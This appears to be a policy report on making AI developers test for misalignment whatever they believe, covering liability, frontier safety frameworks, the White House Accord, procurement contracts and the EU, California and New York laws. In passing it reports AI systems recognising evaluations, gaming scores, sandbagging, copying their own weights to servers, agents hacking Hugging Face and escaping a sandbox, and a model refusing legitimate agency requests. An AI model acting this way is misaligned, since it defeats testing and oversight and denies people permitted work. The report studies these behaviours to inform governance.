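# Requiring AI safety practices whatever developers believe about misalignment

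## What does it mean for safety practice not to depend on belief?

AI safety practice is the work a developer does to find out whether a model could cause serious harm, and to limit that harm. It includes testing the model, monitoring how it behaves in use, restricting what it can access, and sometimes withholding it. Most of this work is voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that drew on more than 100 experts, counted 12 companies that published or updated a document on managing severe risks in 2025, and found only a few jurisdictions starting to turn such practices into law. Where the work is voluntary, how much a company does depends partly on how likely its leaders think the harm is. Those leaders disagree very widely about how likely an AI system is to cause harm by acting against its makers' intentions.

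### Misalignment, loss of control and the people who doubt them

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or behaves in ways, that its developers did not intend. Developers shape a model's behaviour through training rather than writing it line by line, and training can produce behaviour they did not want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Nobody could have seen the problem during training, because going to that spot always meant collecting the coin.

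Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Misalignment makes it more likely, but the system would also need the ability to escape control and an opportunity to do so. A laboratory study in the same review shows a small part of what this might involve. Given the opportunity, a model copied code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers, after the researchers had presented them as its own. If a system kept copying itself to rented computers in several countries, switching off one machine would not stop it. That scenario is hypothetical, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the abilities for it. They also recorded that some experts thought outcomes as severe as human extinction were plausible, while others thought them implausible.

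Their judgement predates a series of incidents in the summer of 2026. In one of these, in July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026) reported on 1 October, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that Yann LeCun has "zero concerns" about these incidents. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, was chief AI scientist at Meta, and now chairs a new company, AMI Labs. He said the agents did what people had asked of them, and that the sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) around them were "leaky and horribly designed". In Seoul on 12 October, he called an AI takeover science fiction (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral AI, has a similar view. In a radio interview included in ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta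 de riesgo de concentración en IA* (8 October 2026), he blamed the incidents on poor design and supervision, and noted that AI is still software running on physical machines that its operators can disconnect.

This report calls a developer dismissive if it puts the risk of serious misalignment so low that it would not, unprompted, spend much on testing for it. The word describes that estimate, and a developer who holds it can still be careful about other things. LeCun told his audience in Seoul that, given proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. Mensch wants companies to build systems that contain and monitor their agents, though *Arthur Mensch, PDG de Mistral AI, accuse les grandes entreprises mondiales* quotes him accusing American rivals of using the safety debate as cover for negligence. These interviews establish that experienced builders of AI still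 held the low estimate after the summer's incidents, but not what AMI Labs or Mistral spend on testing for misalignment.

### Two reasons for taking too little care

A developer can also accept that the risk is real and still take too little care. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in early November 2026 that the need for people to keep control "should ultimately constrain AI progress", according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Later that month Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that his company does not expect it to be safe for its model Claude to develop its own successors without meaningful human supervision, according to NDTV's *Surrendering Human Control To AI?*. Yet both companies had kept releasing advanced models after their leaders called for a slower pace, The Tribune reports, citing the Washington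 Post. They may have judged those particular models safe. Another possible explanation is that a company collects the revenue from a release but bears only a small part of the harm if the release goes badly wrong.

Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gave an example in a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI risk podcast AXRP (*Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*). A release has a 50% chance of earning the company $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. If it is worth, say, $1 trillion and loses all of it in the disaster, its expected loss is only $1 million, so it has a strong financial reason to go ahead. But eight billion lives, at the $10 million each that Filan cites as the figure US regulators use, are worth $80 quadrillion. A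 one-in-a-million chance of losing them is an expected harm of $80 billion, which exceeds the expected gain. Weil's proposal would make developers pay for the harm they cause and for the larger harm they risked, and aims to make the company account for that $80 billion in its decision.

Filan objected that this assumes the people running AI companies "basically know what's up". Suppose the people running one developer do not, and that the developer faces Weil's bet but can also run a testing programme that costs $500 million and would halve the risk. The table shows how much the developer expects to save by running the programme, depending on what it believes and how much of the harm it would have to pay for.

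| Developer's estimate of the risk | It bears only its own loss | It pays for all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million (correct) | $500,000 | $40 billion |
| One in a billion (a thousand times too low) | $500 | $40 million |

Only one of the four figures exceeds the cost of the tests. Making the developer pay for everything multiplies its stake by 80,000. A developer whose estimate of the risk was ten times too low would then expect to save $4 billion by running the tests, and would run them. But a developer whose estimate was close to zero would still skip them.

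Filan also questioned how much of the problem is externality. He said many people put the chance of catastrophe from AI development as a whole above 10%. At that level of risk, self-interest would provide most of the deterrence needed. A 10% chance of losing the company's $1 trillion is an expected loss of $100 billion, twice what it expects to earn, so a selfish but well-informed company would not go ahead unless it thought a rival would release the same thing anyway. The higher the true risk, the more likely it is that a company that goes ahead has misjudged it. Weil called the criticism fair and granted that liability alone would not much worry Meta, where LeCun then worked. He proposed requiring insurance as well, so that a more cautious party has to agree.

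### Four decisions, followed twice

A developer's beliefs about misalignment affect which risks it tests for, how hard it tests, how it reads the results, and whether it holds the system back. Suppose a company has just trained an agent to write, install and repair software for business customers, and the agent has internet access and permission to run code.

In the first case, the company's chief executive is worried about misalignment. Her list of risks includes the usual ones, such as faulty code, leaked customer data, and criminals using the agent to break into networks. It also includes the agent hiding what it has done, evading monitoring, or obstructing attempts to stop it. She sets aside ten weeks to test for these last three, because a quick test can mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests and find loopholes that earn a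 good score without doing the task. In some experiments, models even did worse than usual on tests of ability after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. So her staff disguise the tests as ordinary work, and she brings in outsiders to run other tests. In the sixth week, a log shows that the agent, stuck on a task, found a gap in its sandbox and took the answer from a machine outside. She takes this as evidence that something in the agent's training rewarded getting the answer by any route. She postpones the release by three months, has the model retrained, and then sells it with narrower permissions.

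Now suppose the same model belongs to a company whose chief executive dismisses misalignment. He is a good engineer, and he tests the usual entries properly. He leaves the other three off his list because he regards the model as ordinary software and sees no reason to ask whether it would resist being switched off. If a large customer insists on some test for misalignment, he picks a public one, runs it in an afternoon and gets a clean result, which may only mean that the model recognised the test. If the customer insists on more, he hires the outsiders from the first story, and they find the same log. He takes it as evidence about the sandbox rather than the model, so his engineers close the gap and the agent goes on sale on the planned date.

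His reading is defensible. LeCun read the Hugging Face incident the same way, and the sandbox in the story did have a gap. But the agent may also be inclined to use gaps, and closing this one doesn't show whether it is. The log doesn't show which of these matters more, so each chief executive decides based on what they already believed.

The decisions also come in a sequence, so a rule that covers one can leave the others to the developer. A ban on releasing models with bad test results does nothing about a company that never ran the test, ran a weak one, or classified the result as an ordinary software bug. A duty to test for misalignment puts it on the list of risks to check, but the developer still decides how much effort to put into testing, how to interpret the results and when to release. Even the worried chief executive, who knows the risk, may release early if a competitor launches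 a similar agent in her seventh week, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

### Why the least worried developer matters most

If only one developer in five is dismissive, that might seem a tolerable state of affairs. It is much less tolerable if any one of the five could release a system that endangers everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed the general problem. Several agents can each take a step that affects all of them. Each wants to take it only if it does good on balance, each makes its own estimate, and the estimates contain random errors. If the step is in truth harmful, it happens as soon as one agent errs far enough on the hopeful side. With $N$ agents, each having a probability $p$ of wrongly thinking the step worthwhile, the chance that somebody takes it is

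$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

In one of their cases, the harm is as large as the typical error (one standard deviation), which makes $p$ about 16%. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is then about 50% with four agents and 58% with five, and would be 82% with ten. The outcome depends on the highest estimate, not the average. As Bostrom and colleagues stress, nobody in the model is selfish, so the problem comes from misjudgement alone.

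Their model gives every agent the same chance of error, but real developers differ. If four worried developers each have a 2% chance of releasing a dangerous system by mistake, and one dismissive developer has a 50% chance, there is a 54% chance that at least one of them releases it. Making the four worried developers infallible lowers that only to 50%, while halving the dismissive developer's chance lowers it to 31%.

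Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which agents in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the effect. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that, by their own admission, the historical record does not clearly support the principle. That is a fair point against conformity as a general rule, since many good things began with one person whom everyone else thought mistaken. It bears less on the arithmetic, which holds as long as the step is harmful and the errors are fairly independent. Developers who read the same research will share some errors, and to that extent adding more developers adds less risk. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* adds that agents who learn from what others do are less prone to the mistake. Bostrom and colleagues work out a version of this for agents who cannot even communicate. With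 four such agents, each should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero, whereas an agent alone would act on any positive estimate.

This correction requires a developer to treat its rivals' caution as evidence. People who dismiss the risk tend to explain that caution in other ways. LeCun told Forlini that Amodei is "completely deluded". Mensch suggested that some large companies have an incentive to stress the risks because it limits competition. According to Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most AI developers use, said in September 2026 that there was a "0% chance" that the world would end in 2030, and suggested that companies calling for a slowdown want relief from legal liability. Any of them may be right about someone's motives. But a developer that explains the caution away will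 not learn from it, so the correction is weakest for the developers who most need it.

The curse also works in reverse. When any one of several agents can block a step, the most pessimistic of them decides, and worthwhile things don't happen. A scheme that gave five separate inspectors a veto over every release would have this fault.

### The measures, and one test for all of them

Six kinds of measure might make a developer that dismisses misalignment test and take precautions anyway. Developers can settle on common precautions as industry practice and press one another to follow them. Customers can make certain tests a condition of purchase. A legal duty can require the developer to assess particular risks, take precautions or report to an authority, with a penalty if it doesn't. An independent auditor can check the developer's tests or run new ones. Liability makes the developer pay after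 its system has done harm. Compulsory insurance requires it to find an insurer willing to cover that harm before the system goes on sale.

For each measure, we can ask how many of the four decisions it takes out of the developer's hands. To count them, we can imagine the same release with the measure in force, once under each chief executive, and see which decisions are now the same under both. If the count is zero, the dismissive chief executive still ships on the planned date. A high count does not make a measure good, though, because whoever decides in the developer's place may also judge badly.

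## Can peers and customers impose safety practice without a law?

A developer that dismisses misalignment may still care about its standing among other developers, and it certainly cares about what its customers will buy. Either concern could lead it to run safety tests it thinks are pointless. Governments and companies have tried using peer pressure since 2024, mostly through public promises.

### The promises made in Seoul

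In May 2024, at a summit hosted by the British and South Korean governments, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and several more signed later. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document describing how it would identify, test for and limit severe risks. Each also promised to name the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risk below that level. The companies chose the levels themselves, and the commitments carried no penalty for breaking them.

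A typical framework uses "if-then" rules. Suppose a company worries that its model could break into a well-protected corporate network without human help. It picks a test that would show this ability and a score that counts as a warning. It then says which protections it must have once a model reaches that score, such as filters that block hacking requests. If the protections aren't ready, the company should stop until they are.

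The promises did lead some companies to publish frameworks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, found that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025. Six signatories, including Arthur Mensch's company, Mistral AI, had still not published one when researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, checked for their study. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published a framework.

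### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion could range from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, and a firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best provision from the 12 frameworks on every criterion would score 54%.

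| Part of the framework | Median | Best single company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Limiting risks | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 49% | 75% |

The researchers acknowledge that nuclear power is a harsh standard for such a young industry. The low median is therefore less informative than the gap between 18% and 54%, which consists of measures that most companies have not promised but at least one competitor has. At best, peer pressure would close that gap, because it can only spread precautions that at least one company has already adopted.

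Peers and customers can spread existing safety practices, but few exist for misalignment. Stelling and colleagues describe the industry's measures against loss of control as vastly underdeveloped, and found that companies typically listed open research directions instead of measures. A developer that copied everything its most careful competitor does would still have only a thin plan for a model that resists correction.

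The frameworks also let each company decide which risks to include. OpenAI tracks several forms of autonomy separately, including a model copying itself and a model hiding its abilities during tests. Cohere leaves out autonomy and self-replication because, it says, studies of these risks are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". This complaint has some merit, since the tests are new and can mislead. The Seoul commitments allow a company to wait for better tests, but a company that does no testing until then will learn nothing about these risks in its own models in the meantime.

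The company also keeps control of the later decisions. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, and often left unclear who had the final say. Under a framework like that, the dismissive chief executive from the earlier example could read the log of his agent's escape, call it a sandbox fault, and ship on schedule without breaking any promise.

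These scores rate documents, so a careful company that writes little can score worse than a careless one that writes well. The study gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a rating project that looks at more than the frameworks, gave them 5% and 20%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. None of this affects the quoted wording, which anyone can check and which leaves the decisions with the developer.

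### How voluntary promises weaken

A company can change safety commitments that it wrote itself. xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July 2025, the company released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a public account of a model's properties and test results), although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

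Anthropic's case is more instructive, because the company does not dismiss misalignment and its framework had the highest score. Since 2023 that framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had included a pledge to pause if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The new version relies more on published plans and regular risk reports.

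The unilateralist's curse gives this argument some support, because extra caution by worried developers does little while a dismissive one carries on. But every developer can make the same argument, and each judges for itself how far ahead it is. SaferAI's researchers had already noticed that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could let standards slip across the industry. Peer pressure can weaken safety practice as well as strengthen it, and here it led a company that believed in the risk to loosen its promise.

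### The White House Accord

The most recent collective promise is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, including whether they might hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator should then check it too. An independent committee of the board should oversee both sets of reports.

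Misalignment is now on the list of risks for all six companies. Even Nvidia signed, in the same month that Jensen Huang dismissed talk of catastrophe, which shows that a company can agree to look for a problem its leader doesn't expect to find.

The Accord creates no legal requirement, penalty or federal agency role in overseeing compliance, and it doesn't say what an auditor must test. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported at the end of September that the White House was considering giving the Accord legal force. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The report would therefore be due around the start of February 2027.

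CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the signatories again on 3 December and agreed some dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring alignment. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for its controls, and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against, and the company being audited will write those standards. Still, the dates make the promises easier to check, because journalists will be able to ask in January which companies have hired an auditor.

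### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry ran a similar programme long enough for economists to measure its effects. In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and chemical companies faced public anger and the prospect of stricter laws. In the late 1980s, the American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes that every member had to adopt. It covered pollution, plant safety, transport and dealings with neighbours. For more than a decade, the programme did not require outside certification, and the association did not expel companies for falling short.

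Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using emissions that American factories reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public federal record, for the years 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory with others of its size and industry. They found no sign that members' factories improved faster than those of non-members. If anything, members improved more slowly. King and Lenox argued that membership improved a company's reputation whether or not it did what the programme required, and that nobody punished companies that didn't.

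Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger returned to the question in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Companies choose whether to join, so a simple comparison may reflect the kind of company that joins rather than the programme itself. The two economists corrected for this statistically. Their result was worse for the programme, with members' plants emitting about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-members.

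In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two economists estimated that membership cut accidents by about three a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. So the same programme, with the same members and no sanctions, seems to have failed on pollution but succeeded on accidents. A plausible reason is that emissions drift over the neighbours, whereas an explosion kills a company's own workers and destroys its own plant. If this is right, companies followed the codes when it was in their own interest.

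Shared codes helped chemical companies prevent accidents they already feared, since every chemical manager after Bhopal knew that plants could explode. AI developers also stand to lose from an accident, but a developer who dismisses misalignment doesn't expect one. To that developer, a misalignment test is like a pollution control, an expense with no visible return. The pollution results are therefore probably the better guide to what it would do under a promise with no penalty for breaking it.

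### Making a test a condition of sale

A customer does have a sanction, because it can refuse to buy. Suppose a bank wants the software agent from the earlier example. Its contract can require the dismissive chief executive to have a named outside evaluator spend ten weeks testing whether the agent hides its actions or evades monitoring. It can also require him to attest in a signed statement that the tests took place and that he has handed over all the logs. The contract can give the bank's own engineers a right to inspect, so that they can check the statement, and set a penalty if it is false. He will agree if the sale is worth more to him than the tests cost, whatever he thinks of misalignment.

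The arrangement depends on the size of the sale. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years. No single contract of that size would pay for the $500 million testing programme imagined earlier, though several customers with the same clause might. The arrangement also depends on the bank being worried about misalignment. A bank thinks first of its own accounts and has little reason to pay for tests that would mainly protect strangers. If its managers consider misalignment science fiction, they will not write the clause, so the safety practice still depends on belief, but the customer's instead of the developer's.

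### Signed statements and what they are worth

The US government has long experience with suppliers' signed statements. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. A private person who exposes the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

The defence industry shows how this works when the statement concerns a technical safeguard. The Pentagon requires many contractors to meet 110 cybersecurity requirements, and for years it let them score themselves on a scale from −203 to 110. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, its own consultant told it that the true score was −142. It did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena, and in 2025 it paid $4.6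 million to settle the case. Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, paid $9 million in 2022 after its former head of cybersecurity accused it of misstating its compliance.

The two settlements don't show how common false scores are, because contractors that nobody reports never appear in the record. But they do show that a large error can go unnoticed when the buyer relies on the seller's word. In both cases, finding the error required somebody with inside knowledge. The Pentagon has since moved towards outside checks. Under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme, which began appearing in contracts in November 2025, some contractors may still assess themselves, while others need a certificate from an accredited assessor.

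The False Claims Act is also hard to apply to misalignment, because it punishes only false statements that a contractor makes knowingly, meaning with actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that this depends on what the defendant believed, not on what a reasonable person would have believed. Suppose a contract asks our dismissive chief executive to certify that his agent doesn't pursue unintended goals, and he sincerely signs it without running any tests. If he is wrong, his disbelief in misalignment, which was the reason for having the clause, would make it hard for the government to show that he knew the statement was false or consciously ran the risk.

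A better clause would cover the developer's actions, because he cannot sincerely be mistaken about whether an outside evaluator worked for ten weeks or whether he withheld a log. MORSECORP's self-assessment was partly a matter of judgment, but the requirements were concrete enough for a consultant to count how many the company had met. Once the company had that count, it could no longer claim an honest mistake. No comparable checklist exists yet for misalignment, so contracts would have to specify the work rather than the result.

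### What American governments ask of AI suppliers

Federal rules on buying AI already use several of these tools, mostly for other risks. Under two memoranda the White House budget office issued in April 2025, agencies must test "high-impact" systems before use, monitor them afterwards, keep human oversight, and write contracts that allow continued testing. These duties fall mainly on the agency that uses the system. The memoranda don't call for developers to find out whether their models would hide their actions or resist being switched off.

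The July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* comes closer to regulating a model's inclinations by requiring the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke these terms, the supplier may have to pay the cost of removing the model. Although the order concerns political bias, it shows that a government can write a contract about how a model tends to behave and make the supplier pay for breaking it. California's 2024 purchasing guidelines, which require suppliers to disclose generative AI in what they sell and agencies to assess its risks, also contain no test for misalignment.

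Government security vetting is the strongest case of a customer imposing practices on a developer. Anthropic went through an 18-month review before it received clearance to support classified projects, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It also passed the federal programme that certifies cloud services, at the highest level for unclassified work. A developer can't pass such a review just by believing it is secure. But the review covers only the protection of data and facilities from outsiders, so a developer could pass every part and still have a misaligned model.

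The same court order describes another purchasing rule, which reduces a supplier's say over safety. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts it gives up the right to forbid particular lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and the resulting dispute is the best-documented case of a large customer and an AI developer disagreeing over safety.

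### When the customer wants fewer restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Department of War asked the company to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei told officials that, based on its training and testing, Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

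The department held that elected governments decide how to fight wars, within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto. It also worried that a model trained to refuse some tasks might refuse a legitimate one at a bad moment. Something similar had happened in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with how Anthropic resolved the problem, but a refusal in combat would be harder to correct.

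On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He gave the company until five o'clock on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Just over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth's department then designated the company a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier from defence contracts because of possible sabotage or spying.

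Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws, and so far it has won one case and lost the other. On 27 August, the California court held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. It also found that Anthropic could not access or alter Claude once the department had installed it. The law in that case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled two to one for the department under the other law, which covers the same risk from "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply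 Chain Risk* (2026) reports. It also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*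 lists the case as ongoing in November. Until the full court acts, the department can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts, while the California injunction blocks the broader measures.

Whichever court is right about the label, the department can choose its suppliers, as the California judge said. That power alone puts pressure on a supplier that imposes restrictions when its competitors don't. The department also used the contract tools described above, asking its contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and several technology trade associations also backed it. But this support does little to change what the department can get as long as a competitor will accept terms that Anthropic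 refuses.

The dispute was about permitted uses, and it doesn't show that the Pentagon opposes testing for misalignment. The majority's reasoning points towards more testing. The judges accepted that the department could reasonably fear a supplier building hidden limits into a model, and a customer with that fear has good reason to want tests for any hidden behaviour, including behaviour the supplier never intended. The government also conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, which seems a reason to test them all.

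### How many decisions change hands

Under a pledge like the Accord, both chief executives would have misalignment on their list of risks when they released the agent. She would still spend ten weeks on the tests and he an afternoon, because the companies write their own standards. He would again read the log as a sandbox fault and ship on time. The only change for him would be that he had to list misalignment as a risk, and that would last only as long as he thought the promise worth keeping.

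The bank's contract goes further by naming the risks, fixing the ten weeks and choosing the evaluator, so both chief executives now run the same tests. If the contract also lets the bank judge the results, the bank decides whether the agent's escape from its sandbox is disqualifying. The contract then covers three of the four decisions, and it covers the fourth for the bank's own purchase, because the bank can decline delivery.

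However, the bank's refusal protects only the bank. The dismissive chief executive may still sell the same agent to everybody else, and he may already have been running it for months inside his own company, where no customer's contract applies. Customers could delay the release itself only if enough of them refused together that he could not afford to go ahead without them. Those customers would all have to take seriously a risk that he dismisses.

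## What must developers do by law, whatever they believe?

A customer that insists on tests protects only itself, but a law binds every developer that does business in a given place. It also gives developers who dismiss misalignment a new reason to comply. If a regulator can fine a company for skipping a test, the company's expected loss depends on the size of the fine and the chance of getting caught, even if its chief executive thinks a rogue agent is science fiction.

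A law can require safety practices regardless of a developer's beliefs only if someone else can check whether the developer complied. If the law requires "appropriate" measures against "material" risks and lets the developer decide what those words mean, the developer's beliefs still determine what it must do. Three laws now put safety duties on the developers of the most capable models: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three cover loss of control, but they differ in how much they leave to the developer's judgment.

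Each law applies to models trained with a very large amount of computing, measured in arithmetic operations. California and New York impose their heavier duties only on "large frontier developers", which train such models and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
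| In force | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Training compute | Above $10^{25}$ operations | Above $10^{26}$ operations | Above $10^{26}$ operations |
| Revenue threshold for heavier duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, plus a 24-hour warning if lives are in imminent danger |
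| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### Europe's route from a list of risks to a release

The AI Act sets only general duties for these models. A provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce "systemic" risks (large-scale risks specific to the most capable models), report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The details are in a voluntary code, whose safety chapter was written by independent experts. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lays out a sequence of steps that a company must complete before it puts a model on the market.

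The company begins by drawing up its own list of risks, which must include four that the Code specifies: loss of control, large-scale cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. The appendices, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, define loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They give misalignment, deception and power-seeking as possible sources. A signatory must therefore include loss of control even if it finds the risk far-fetched, and it must write scenarios of how the risk might come about.

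Next, the company analyses each risk. Its evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art" and must use techniques that reduce the chance of the model deceiving its testers, for example by hiding what it can do. The testers need relevant experience, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough time. For most risks, the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate. Independent outsiders must also run evaluations, unless the company searched early and found nobody qualified, or the model is no riskier than one that has already completed the process.

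The Code then leaves the company much of the judgment about whether the risk is acceptable. As a signatory, the company defines its own "appropriate systemic risk tiers", measurable levels based on what the model can do. For each of the four specified risks, at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The company must explain how it will use the tiers to decide what risk is acceptable, and add a safety margin in case the tests understate the risk. If the risk fails the company's own criteria, the company may not go ahead. It must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections and repeat the assessment.

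Finally, the company reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and include the test results and any available reports from outside evaluators. It must also hand over any record of the model's behaviour that materially helps to explain a risk.

If the dismissive chief executive signed the Code, he would have to test his software agent for loss of control over several weeks, instead of running a public benchmark in an afternoon. He would also have to let outsiders do the same, and they would probably find the log of the agent's escape from its sandbox. He could still blame the escape on a fault in the sandbox. He could also set his first tier for loss of control at a model that can keep itself running on stolen servers for a month, and declare the risk acceptable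 because his agent can't do that. But he would have to put this reasoning in writing and send it to the regulator, the AI Office, which would also have the outsiders' report. The AI Office can challenge his tier as too high, because the Code defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing and reducing the risk.

### What a company must do if it doesn't sign

Some developers have refused to sign the Code, but they must still comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that doesn't sign must "demonstrate compliance through other means". SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those related to loss of control, comes from the Act itself. A company that doesn't sign avoids the Code's specific terms, such as the 20 days and the outside evaluators,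 and can argue that another method works as well, but it has more paperwork and less legal certainty. Signing isn't a complete defence either, because the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider for an intentional or negligent breach. A provider therefore can't escape a fine just by showing that its chief executive sincerely believed the risk was imaginary. Under the False Claims Act, that sincerity would probably protect against liability.

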